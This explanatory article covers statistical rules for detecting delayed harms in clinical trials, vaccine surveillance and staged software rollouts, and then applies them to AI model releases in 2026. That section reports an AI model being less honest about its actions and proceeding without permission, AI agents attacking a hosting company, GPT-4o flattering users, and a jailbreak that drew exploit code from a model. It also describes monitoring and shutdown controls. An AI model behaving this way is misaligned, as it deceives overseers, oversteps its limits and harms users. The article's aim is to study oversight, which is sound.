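Even after a committee stops enrolment, results may keep arriving from patients who have started treatment. Hampson and Jennison (2013), in *Group sequential tests for delayed responses*, call these patients pipeline subjects. In the ASCLEPIOS stroke trial, which measured disability after 90 days, the monitoring board recommended closing recruitment when 140 patients had results and another 89 had incomplete records. The measurement in this trial comes late whether or not the treatment is slow to act.

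The pending results can change the conclusion. Hampson and Jennison imagine a cholesterol trial that stops with a z-score of 2.4, just above its boundary of 2.3. When the remaining results arrive, the z-score falls to 2.1, and it is unclear whether the trial has succeeded. The pending patients need not have done badly for this to happen. If 28 results were in and 16 were pending, as in a design they work out for this trial, a z-score of about 0.3 among the last 16 would be enough:

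(√28 × 2.4 + √16 × 0.3) / √44 ≈ 2.1

*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* had already warned of such contradictions, but predicted they would be serious only when results take too long to arrive.

Hampson and Jennison's solution is to separate the decision to stop enrolling from the verdict on the treatment:

1. At each look, the committee compares the z-score with an upper and a lower boundary. If the score is between them, enrolment continues.
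2. If the score crosses either boundary, enrolment stops permanently and the investigators wait for the pending results.
3. They then test all the results against a separate threshold, which determines whether the treatment has succeeded.

In the cholesterol design, this last threshold is well below the upper boundary. Requiring it to be at least the conventional 1.96 reduces efficiency very little. A fall from 2.4 to 2.1 could therefore still count as a success.

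One version of the method sets the threshold so that, for an ineffective treatment, the chance that a promising score falls below it equals the chance that a poor score rises above it. The falls then remove as many false successes as the rises add, so the type I error rate stays at the planned level.

Reversals are rare overall, with a probability of at most 1% in the cholesterol design, but they are common when the score only just reaches a boundary. In a trial with a single interim look and results pending for 30% of the maximum sample, the pending results overturn a promising score exactly on the upper boundary 54% of the time if the treatment is useless. They overturn an unpromising score exactly on the lower boundary 37% of the time if the treatment works as well as hoped.

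If a trial stops enrolling because its early results look poor, some trialists may be uncomfortable declaring success later. Schüürhuis, Wassmer and colleagues (2024) describe a later version by Jennison and Hampson that rules this out, in *Two-stage group-sequential designs with delayed responses*. Schüürhuis and colleagues also found that designs which plan for pending results perform only slightly better overall than ordinary ones, and concluded that practical convenience can guide the choice. The stronger reason to plan for pending results is to settle in advance what happens if the late results disagree with the early ones.

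The method suits outcomes measured at a fixed time. In a survival trial, patients can keep adding information for years, and Hampson and Jennison consider it unrealistic to wait for complete follow-up. They suggest counting only a defined set of data as pending, such as events that occur while staff prepare the interim analysis. The tremelimumab investigators, however, kept recording deaths for more than two years after their futility stop.

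### What a late look can still save

Waiting for better data means that more patients have already enrolled, so stopping the trial protects fewer people. In another of Hampson and Jennison's examples, one patient enrols each day, the outcome takes 90 days and preparing the data takes another 30. The first look uses results from 56 patients, but by then 176 of a possible 400 have enrolled. If outcomes were immediate, a trial with three analyses would need about 30% fewer patients on average than one with no interim looks. About half of that reduction is lost when enrolled patients whose results are not yet available make up a quarter of the maximum sample.

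Delayed outcomes affect the saving in time much less than the saving in participants. In the same example, a design chosen to reach a conclusion quickly takes 360 days on average, compared with 484 days without interim looks, a saving of 124 days. If outcomes were immediate, the saving would be 123 days. A late look can therefore still help patients outside the trial, who get an effective treatment sooner, even when it spares few people inside it.

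In the lung cancer trial, stopping at the futility look would keep only about 225 people from joining. Enrolment would be complete four and a half months later, and stopping then could only shorten treatment for patients still taking the drug and save the cost of further follow-up.

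## Monitoring for harm that appears late

A harm rule may let a dangerous treatment continue if the harm appears late, because the early data look too good. If a benefit appears late, a futility rule may stop a treatment that works, though the designer can reduce that risk by analyzing the data later.

A mistaken decision to continue will probably be discovered, unlike a mistaken stop for futility, because data keep arriving. But people are injured in the meantime, and stopping the trial may come too late for those already exposed if the damage develops even after they end treatment.

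### What a record without events can rule out

Suppose nobody in a group has had the harmful event. If the true rate is λ per person-month and the group has accumulated F person-months of follow-up, the probability of seeing no events is exp(−λF). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

exp(−λF) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / F ≈ 3 / F

Any higher rate would have produced at least one event with probability above 95%. But F can include only the time in which the harm could have occurred. If the harm starts after a delay T, a person followed for a time t contributes t − T to F, or nothing if t is shorter than T.

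In the table, 100,000 people start using a new drug or AI system on the same day, and none of them has the event. The limits are in events per 100,000 people per 30-day month.

| Days of follow-up | Upper limit if harm can start at once | Person-months after day 60 | Upper limit if harm starts on day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 0 | No limit |
| 60 | 1.5 | 0 | No limit |
| 61 | 1.5 | 3,333 | 90 |
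| 90 | 1 | 100,000 | 3 |
| 180 | 0.5 | 400,000 | 0.75 |

After 30 days, the clean record is compatible with any rate of harm from day 60 onwards. Following a million people for 30 days would tighten the limit on immediate harm tenfold but would give no limit on late harm.

Rapid growth has a similar effect. If the number of people exposed doubles every month, only about a quarter of the total follow-up time falls more than two months after a person's exposure, and about an eighth falls more than three months after.

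A Bayesian calculation leads to the same conclusion. Suppose an analyst gives a product a 90% probability of being harmless, a 5% probability of causing 10 events per 100,000 people per month from the first day, and a 5% probability of causing events at the same rate but only from day 60. After 30 days without an event among 100,000 people, immediate harm is almost impossible, because it would have caused about ten events. The probability of late harm rises from 5% to 5.3%, because the data have eliminated one of the alternatives. Further days without an event start to reduce that probability only after day 60.

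The bound also assumes that somebody records every event. If half go unreported, the correct bound is twice as high. For events that also happen without the treatment, such as heart attacks, the analyst needs a comparison group.

### How strong the evidence of harm must be

Committees usually accept weaker evidence for harm than for benefit, because a false claim of benefit changes how doctors treat patients outside the trial and can do damage for years. To stop for harm, a committee needs to show only that exposing more participants is no longer justified. An unnecessary stop for harm also doesn't raise the type I error rate for benefit, because it cannot put a useless drug on the market.

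A trial still needs a separate boundary for harm, because a treatment that has failed to show a benefit isn't necessarily dangerous. *Early Termination of Clinical Trials for Futility* (Ellenberg and Shaw, 2022) describes a trial of vesnarinone, a heart failure drug. The interim trend in deaths was unfavorable enough to cross a futility boundary but not the boundary for harm. Patients taking the drug reported a better quality of life, so the committee let the trial continue. The trial eventually found that the drug increased deaths, and more so at the higher dose.

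The same trial shows how a favourable prior can hide trouble. Halfway through, the predictive probability of success was 28% under a prior based on an earlier positive trial, but less than 0.01% under a prior that spread its weight over a wide range of effects.

A Bayesian harm rule for a delayed effect can take this form:

stop if P(HR* > m, given the data) > c

The margin m is the smallest increase in the hazard that would justify stopping, and c is the probability of harm required to stop. The designer can derive c from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If continuing with a harmful treatment is L times as bad as stopping a harmless one, stopping has the lower expected loss once the probability of harm exceeds 1/(1 + L). With L = 4, the threshold is 20%. A threshold of 95% would imply that stopping a harmless treatment is 19 times as bad as continuing with a harmful one.

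A low threshold works only with a sensible margin and prior. With m = 1 and a prior centred on no effect, the probability of harm is 50% before the first patient enters, so a 20% threshold would stop every trial at the start. The committee can review the data again next month, so continuing often risks only one more month of harm rather than all the harm the treatment would ever do. That justifies a somewhat higher threshold than the formula gives.

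OHDSI (2024), a research network that analyses health records, proposes a rule of this kind for vaccines, with 95% as an example threshold. Its slides list as an advantage that the rule doesn't need a fixed analysis plan. A designer should still simulate the planned schedule, because Massonnaud and colleagues found that repeated looks produce more false alarms when the prior is wrong.

None of these choices lets the rule respond to a late harm before people have been exposed for longer than T, because the harm has not yet begun. A designer can therefore require positive evidence of safety, such as a high probability that HR* is below the margin, before exposing more people.

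### Why safety trials often run to completion

A large trial of a rotavirus vaccine combined both requirements. The concern was intussusception, in which part of an infant's bowel folds into itself. An earlier rotavirus vaccine had raised the risk more than 20-fold between 3 and 14 days after vaccination, and over 500,000 US infants had received it before its withdrawal (Davis, 2013, *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*).

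*Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* describes two safety criteria for the new vaccine. The ratio of vaccine cases to placebo cases must never reach preset unsafe boundaries, whether cases are counted for 7 days after a dose or for 42. At the end of the trial, the 95% upper limit on the relative risk over 42 days must be no higher than 10. The 7-day window is useful because a burst of cases in the first week could be hard to see in the 42-day total.

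Because of the second criterion, a safety trial often continues despite reassuring interim results. With 100 events split evenly between two equal groups, the hazard ratio is 1 but its 95% upper limit is about 1.48. With 600 events, also split evenly, the limit falls to 1.17. Stopping at 100 events would not rule out an increase in risk of almost half, and it would cut short the follow-up most likely to reveal a late harm.

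Ellenberg and Shaw give the example of the PRECISION trial, which compared the heart risks of three common painkillers. The aim was to measure their relative safety, so finding no difference was not a reason to stop. The committee would have ended the trial early only if one drug had been clearly more dangerous.

They make a related argument about treatments that millions already use. The Women's Health Initiative stopped its trial of hormone therapy because of harm, long after it was clear that the therapy did not protect the heart. Most gynaecologists believed in the treatment, and an early finding of little or no effect might not have changed their practice. This is a good reason to continue a trial, but only while participants face no clear excess risk and know what the trial is trying to find out.

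### Rofecoxib: when did the risk begin?

The APPROVe trial tested whether three years of treatment with rofecoxib, a painkiller Merck sold as Vioxx, would prevent polyps from returning in the large bowel. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that 1,287 patients received 25 mg of the drug a day and 1,299 received a placebo. Outside experts who didn't know which group a patient was in confirmed each heart attack, stroke or other event caused by a blood clot. An external board reviewed the safety data periodically, but the trial had no formal stopping rule. It ended on 30 September 2004, about two months early, and Merck withdrew the drug that month.

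The last column of the table shows the results of a Bayesian harm rule with a margin of 1.5 and a very weak prior. The rule assumes a constant event rate within each row.

| Time since entry | Events, rofecoxib and placebo | Events per 100 patient-years | Relative risk (95% interval) | Probability that the drug raised the rate by more than half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months 0–18 | 22 and 20 | 1.33 and 1.13 | 1.18 (0.64–2.15) | 22% |
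| Months 19–36 | 24 and 6 | 1.71 and 0.38 | 4.45 (1.77–13.32) | Over 99% |
| Whole trial | 46 and 26 | 1.50 and 0.78 | 1.92 (1.19–3.11) | 85% |

A committee whose rule was to stop at a probability of 50% would have stopped if it had seen the complete data, but would have continued if it had seen only each person's first 18 months.

Bresalier and colleagues reported that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months. If that was right, patients taking rofecoxib for a few weeks faced little extra risk, and earlier studies had been too short to detect it. The paper cites a pooled analysis of more than 28,000 patients that found no significant increase in risk compared with a placebo or with painkillers other than naproxen. That analysis covered about 14,000 patient-years, an average of six months per patient.

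In 2006 the journal corrected the paper. HealthDay's *NEJM Issues Correction on 2005 Vioxx Study* explains that the test of whether the relative risk changed over time had used time itself, although the paper's methods section specified the logarithm of time. The correction deleted the statement that event rates were similar for the first 18 months. The cardiologist Steven Nissen cited a newly released report to argue that the curves generally began to separate within four to six months. NEJM Clinician (2006) quotes the journal's statistical consultant, who said that "one could not conclude from the data" that a shorter course was safe.

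Another problem was that the trial counted only events during treatment or within 14 days of the last dose. In the rofecoxib group, 32% of people stopped treatment early, compared with 25% in the placebo group. The statistician Stephen Lagakos warned that these departures might have biased the results. If people who developed high blood pressure on the drug were more likely to stop taking it and more likely to have a heart attack later, the trial would have missed some of the harm.

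The original figures were weak evidence for an 18-month delay in any case. The interval for the first 18 months, 0.64 to 2.15, includes the 1.92 found over the whole trial. Most of the change between the two periods came from the placebo group, whose event rate fell by two thirds, while the rate with rofecoxib rose by less than a third. Delayed harm from the drug would not lower the event rate in the placebo group, so chance probably exaggerated the change.

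In a later analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), researchers tried to follow all the patients for at least a year after they stopped treatment and obtained data on 84% of them. Heart attacks, strokes or certain deaths occurred in 59 patients in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group, a hazard ratio of 1.79. The ratio did not change much over time, and the results were compatible with an early increase in risk that lasted for a year after treatment.

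The evidence therefore favours an early risk that was hard to see, although it does not establish when the risk began. Rofecoxib also raised blood pressure within four weeks, and reports of heart failure and related conditions in the two groups began to diverge at about five months. By the end, 17 patients in the rofecoxib group and 4 in the placebo group had been affected. Assuming a long delay would have been cautious in a futility rule, but here it made short-term use seem safer than the data justified.

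### MaxSPRT: checking for harm as data arrive

US health agencies wanted to detect such problems sooner, partly because of rofecoxib and the earlier rotavirus vaccine. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several health care organisations, began checking electronic records every week. Its statisticians needed a test that accounted for such frequent checks.

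They started with the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two explanations for the number of events. Let u be the number expected from background rates and c the number observed. The test asks how much better the data fit a risk multiplied by a chosen factor r than an unchanged risk:

log-likelihood ratio = c × ln(r) − (r − 1) × u

Davis recalls that investigators could reach opposite conclusions about a vaccine solely because they had chosen different values of r. With 120 events observed and 100 expected, for example, the log-likelihood ratio is +1.9 if r is 1.2 and −16.8 if r is 2. The same data favour a 20% increase over no increase, but strongly favour no increase over a doubling.

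Martin Kulldorff, a statistician, solved this with the maximised sequential probability ratio test (MaxSPRT), which uses the value of r that best fits the data, c/u:

log-likelihood ratio = c × ln(c/u) − (c − u) if c is greater than u, and 0 otherwise

A signal occurs when the ratio exceeds a critical value. The designer chooses the overall chance of a false signal and the maximum length of surveillance, which together determine the critical value. This value accounts for every look at the data.

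*Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (Jeong, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to past data as if monitoring month by month. By 30 September 2021, 11 cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, had been recorded after a first mRNA dose in people aged 18 to 39, compared with about 1.6 expected from background rates. To avoid signals for trivial increases, the study tested against a risk above the background rate. Its figures imply a factor of 1.5, which raises the expected number to 2.4 and gives a log-likelihood ratio of 8.2, enough for a signal.

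Korea's health authority recognised the link between mRNA vaccines and myocarditis on 14 March 2022, five and a half months later. The time gained in practice would have been shorter, because Korean insurance claims can take three months or more to become available. Reports from other countries had made doctors more alert to myocarditis, which may have inflated the number of diagnoses.

Postponing the first look often helps when testing for futility, but for harm, Silva and Kulldorff recommend testing whenever new data arrive, in *Continuous versus group sequential analysis*. In *Sequential Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, Kulldorff and Silva found that delaying the start of surveillance has only logistical benefits. Requiring a minimum number of events before a signal is more useful, because it prevents one early case from triggering an alarm. With the overall false-alarm rate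 fixed, this requirement can increase power and shorten the average time to a signal.

### People whose risk window is still open

Vaccine monitors usually count events within a fixed risk window, such as 42 days after vaccination. During a busy campaign, many people are still partway through that window. Comparing their events so far with the number expected over the full 42 days could make a harmful vaccine look safe.

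Greene, Kulldorff and colleagues (2011), in *Near real‐time vaccine safety surveillance with partially accrued data*, reduce the expected number to match the part of the window that has elapsed, and then reduce it again for records that have not yet arrived. Slides by Yih (2013) give an example in which 3.3 events are expected in the first two weeks of a 42-day window. Hospital admissions account for 25% of events, but only 5% of their records have arrived. Emergency departments account for the other 75%, and 60% of those records have arrived. The adjusted number is

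3.3 × (0.25 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.60) = 1.5

If the monitors then find five events, the ratio of observed to expected is 3.3 instead of 1.5, and the log-likelihood ratio is 2.5 instead of 0.4.

Another version of the test compares two periods in the same people, a risk window and a later comparison window. Greene and colleagues count an event only after the corresponding week has passed in both windows. Otherwise, events in the risk window would be counted sooner because it comes first, and the vaccine would look more dangerous than it is.

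These adjustments prevent missing follow-up from counting as safe follow-up, but they don't model a delayed harm. Suppose a vaccine triples the event rate only in the last two weeks of a six-week window. Among people vaccinated four weeks ago, the expected rate ratio is still 1. Over the full six weeks it is only 1.67, because the average includes four weeks with no added risk. The count excludes any harm that starts in week seven.

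### A stroke signal that faded

Most of the project's early signals were false. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reports ten signals in three years, of which nine proved spurious and one led to a change in national vaccination policy. The project monitored five vaccines for five to seven outcomes each. If each of those 25 to 35 tests had a 5% chance of a false signal, chance would have produced only one or two. The other false signals probably came from problems that a sequential test cannot correct, such as inaccurate background rates, changes in diagnostic coding and unsuitable comparison groups.

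A more recent signal concerned strokes after Pfizer's updated COVID-19 booster in people aged 65 and over. *mRNA COVID-19 bivalent booster vaccine safety update* (Shimabukuro, CDC, 2023) describes a weekly sequential test that compared days 1–21 after the booster with days 22–42. The rate ratio was 1.92 at first but fell to 1.26 by April 2023, with 158 strokes in the first period and 145 in the second. The rate ratio had not met the criterion for a signal in the previous ten weekly analyses. CDC continued to recommend the booster while it investigated.

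The investigators found that strokes in days 22–42 had been unusually rare, which made the first three weeks look dangerous by comparison. When they compared boosted people with eligible people who had not had the booster, the rate ratio was 1.01. *Ischemic stroke after bivalent mRNA COVID-19 vaccination and influenza vaccination*, a later study with 6,510 strokes, estimated a ratio of 0.94 for the first three weeks (95% interval 0.63 to 1.41) and found similar results for the full six weeks.

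A late harm would distort the same comparison in the other direction. If a vaccine caused strokes only in the fourth and fifth weeks, the extra cases would fall in the comparison period, the ratio would drop below 1, and the vaccine would appear to prevent strokes in the first three weeks. The monitors would need a comparison group that had not yet received the vaccine to detect such a harm.

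## How AI rollouts are staged and halted, and how late their effects appear

The stroke comparison misled CDC because everyone in it had already received the booster. A staged rollout can avoid this problem for a while, since the people waiting for the next stage are an unexposed comparison group. Software companies use such groups to test updates automatically. The companies that build the most capable AI models also release them in stages, but they have relied on judgement when deciding to halt, usually after days or weeks of evidence.

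### Uber's automated rollouts

In *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019), Zhao, Liu and Deb describe a system built at the ride-hailing company Uber. The system gives a new feature to a small share of users, then to larger shares, while comparing users who have the feature with users who don't. If an important metric deteriorates, it stops the expansion and alerts the developer.

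Zhao and colleagues compare three ways of deciding when to expand a rollout. A time-based schedule follows a fixed timetable. A power-based schedule waits until the current group is large enough to reveal a deterioration of a chosen size. A risk-based schedule uses a Bayesian estimate of the risk of expanding further.

The system checks its metrics continuously, so it needs a test that allows for repeated looks. Uber uses a relative of the MaxSPRT test from vaccine monitoring. Instead of using only the effect size that best fits the data, the mixture version described in Uber's *Under the Hood of Uber's Experimentation Platform* (2018) averages the likelihood ratio over many possible effect sizes. In its standard form, these sizes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. If the observed difference between the groups is d, with variance V, then

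likelihood ratio = √(V / (V + τ²)) × exp(τ²d² / (2V(V + τ²)))

The test raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 20, which keeps the chance of a false alarm at about 5% however often the system checks.

Suppose an update raises the share of users whose app crashes in a day from 1.0% to 1.2%. With 60,000 users in each group, about 600 users in the control group and 720 in the update group would have a crash on the first day. If τ is 0.2 percentage points, the ratio would be about 45, so the system would stop the update within a day.

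Crash rates and trip bookings, two of the metrics Uber monitors, respond this quickly. For slower effects, the power-based schedule has the same weakness as a clinical trial that analyses its data after a set number of enrolments. A large company can reach the required number of users in hours, long before the delay (T) has passed for any of them. A fixed timetable could allow for the delay, but only if someone chose it with the delay in mind.

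Some software companies plan for slower effects. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes LinkedIn's practice of testing a new feature for about a week, with users split evenly between the old and new versions, to cover both weekdays and weekends. When the long-term effect may differ from the early one, the company can keep a small group, called a holdout, on the old version for longer. Detecting a late harm would require a holdout.

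### Five decisions to hold back an AI model

Between June and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic restricted or paused several of their most capable models.

| Decision | Who decided | Main evidence | Timing | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn, 12 June | US government; Anthropic complied | A report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards | 3 days after release; access returned after 19 days | The government lifting its order |
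| GPT-5.6 limited to a preview, 26 June | OpenAI, at the US government's request | The model's capabilities, especially in cybersecurity | From launch; general release set for 13 days later | Further testing and talks with the government |
| Internal use of a long-running model paused, reported 20 July | OpenAI | Failures that earlier tests had missed | During limited internal use | New tests, training and monitoring |
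| Training slowed, reported 18 August | OpenAI | A security incident and new cybersecurity evaluations | Two weeks for the main pause, longer for some work | Stronger isolation, monitoring and evidence of alignment |
| GPT-6.1 Astra held back, 28 September | OpenAI | Poor results in internal tests | Before launch | No specific test or date announced |

Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. A US order on 12 June barred foreign nationals from both. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department.

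Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration.

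The government therefore acted on a possible route to harm, with no harmful event reported. That can be reasonable if the first event might be a disaster, since waiting for 35 events, as the CAST board did, could mean waiting for 35 disasters. But withdrawing a model reduces the risk very little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, though it named the models it tested, so others could check.

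Access returned on 1 July with a new classifier, an automated filter that screens requests and responses. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The 99% figure measures protection against one known technique, not how often Fable 5 would cause harm in use.

### What a two-week preview can detect

*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) traced the GPT-5.6 preview to talks between OpenAI and two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. Twenty partners received access, according to a Bloomberg figure quoted by The Stack, a technology news site. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal,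 2026) reported that the preview would probably last a couple of weeks. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) gave the general release date as Thursday 9 July.

According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the preview was meant to test whether the safeguards prevented misuse and whether legitimate users could still work normally. Two weeks may be enough to learn whether a filter keeps interrupting ordinary work.

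The preview could show much less about rare or late harms. Suppose all 20 partners started on the first day and none had a serious incident in 13 days. By the calculation used earlier for a record without events, those 260 partner-days would put the upper limit on the incident rate at 3/260 per partner-day, or about one incident per partner every three months. A partner with thousands of users would provide much more evidence about immediate harms, but no partner could provide any about a harm that takes three weeks to appear.

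OpenAI also used more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in units of an older chip, to search automatically for broad jailbreaks. Such searches give developers an advantage over drug trials, because the weakness is already there and a developer can find in days what attackers might otherwise take months to discover. Developers can't speed up a change in users' habits in the same way.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. In July, during limited internal use, staff observed failures that existing tests had not captured and that depended on how long the model had been working. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved the model's training, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

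A test that ends after an hour is censored at one hour, as patient E's record was at three months. But longer tasks can have more failures even without a delayed effect. If a model has a constant 1% chance of an unwanted action in each hour, about 10% of ten-hour tasks will include at least one. To detect a delayed effect, the analyst would have to compare the hazard in the tenth hour with the hazard in the first.

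### Pauses during training and testing

In August, OpenAI stopped some work before release because its AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because of concerns about a new model called Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that after a few days of internal evaluations, and with expert advice, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity capability defined in its safety policy.

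OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while researchers trained smaller models and looked for evidence that those models behaved as intended. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

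OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard was cautious because it treated uncertainty about the danger as a reason to pause, much as the rotavirus trial required positive evidence that the vaccine was safe enough. However, the two weeks were mostly time for engineering, and nobody was waiting for a late effect to appear. Staff strengthened the isolation of their systems and extended monitoring, and many tasks stayed paused until they had been moved to the new systems.

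A month later, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had planned to launch it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

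The Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release and was turning to future models. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay. He also reported that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before and would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Neither report gives a score or date that would determine when the company could proceed.

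Comparing a model with its predecessor is a sensible safety test because the predecessor serves as a control. But OpenAI didn't say publicly how large the difference was. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, supported the decision to halt the rollout but pointed out that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed might leave the underlying problem in place.

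### No published rule for events or follow-up

No AI developer appears to have published a stopping rule like those used in clinical trials, specifying the number of events or the posterior probability of harm that would halt a release. None appears to have set a minimum time that one group must use a model before the next group receives it.

Developers publish conditions for stopping. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent evaluator METR, lists commitments to halt development if worrying capabilities emerge before protections are ready, as well as timetables for evaluations before, during and after deployment. These conditions mostly concern what a model can do in a test. A developer can act on them before anyone is harmed, but they don't specify how much follow-up is enough once people are using the model.

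Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI cannot deploy a model at the "high" capability level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the process. Like that group, a clinical trial's monitoring committee only advises, but its members come from outside the sponsor. Barez argued for independent oversight for this reason.

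According to OpenAI, if its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This is close to a stopping rule with a threshold of one unexplained event. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it watches.

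OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides the life of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Researchers contain models in isolated environments, staff test and closely monitor them during internal use, and external deployment adds protection against large-scale misuse. According to a Japanese newspaper report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training takes place without an internet connection, work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and research systems can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Stopping a model quickly limits the damage from a harm that someone has already noticed, but it doesn't help detect harms that appear slowly.

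OpenAI's policy for complying with EU and Californian law sets a longer interval. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the company will check at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. This limits the time between reviews but doesn't require six months of observation before a model reaches more people.

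Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that developers be legally required, among other things, to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would not set a minimum follow-up period for public users. If staff used the model for other work during the wait, a 90-day wait would leave 30 days to observe a problem that takes 60 days to emerge, and a 60-day wait would leave no time to observe it.

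### GPT-4o: three days to recognise a bad update

An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is often cited as a case in which a short test missed a slow harm. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

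Before launch, the model had done well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a randomised comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. One change in the update rewarded the model for user approval, measured by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the part of the training that had limited sycophancy.

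In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The main fault was the measure rather than the length of the test, because the model was already sycophantic in its first conversation. Users approved of being flattered, so another month of the same ratings might have strengthened the case for release. Uber's sequential test would also have missed the problem if its metric had been user approval, because it would have detected an improvement.

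When about 500 million people use a chatbot each week, a change in its tone can become obvious within three days. OpenAI protected users by ending the exposure after about five days, so we can't tell from the episode how long flattery takes to affect someone's decisions or relationships, or what would have happened after five months.

### Chatbot dependence over four weeks

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed people for longer and measured outcomes closer to the harm in question. They randomly assigned 981 adults to one of nine conditions and asked them to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Each condition paired text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The team measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and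 problematic use.

The voice versions at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among people who used them heavily. Across all nine versions, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less.

The trial can't establish that the second result is a delayed harm that heavy users reached first. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of resulting from it. Everyone was also in the trial for the same four weeks, so a difference between light and heavy users is a difference in dose. To estimate a delay, an analyst has to compare the same groups at different times after they start.

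The study also had no group without a chatbot. The random assignment can therefore show whether voice differs from text, but not whether using a chatbot makes people more dependent than not using one. If all nine versions caused the same slow increase in dependence, comparing them would not reveal it.

The four-week trial is long enough to detect a large difference between versions that appears within a month, but it provides no evidence about a harm that starts later. A longer trial would need a randomised group that receives access only at the end, which is difficult to arrange when anyone can open a free account.

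### Endoscopists after three months with AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of a change that takes months. It covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 to highlight possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. In a trial at these centres, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used AI, so the same doctors continued to perform some colonoscopies without it.

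The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before AI was introduced. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer).

| Period and type of examination | Patients | With an adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI, unaided | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
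| Three months after, unaided | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, with AI | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

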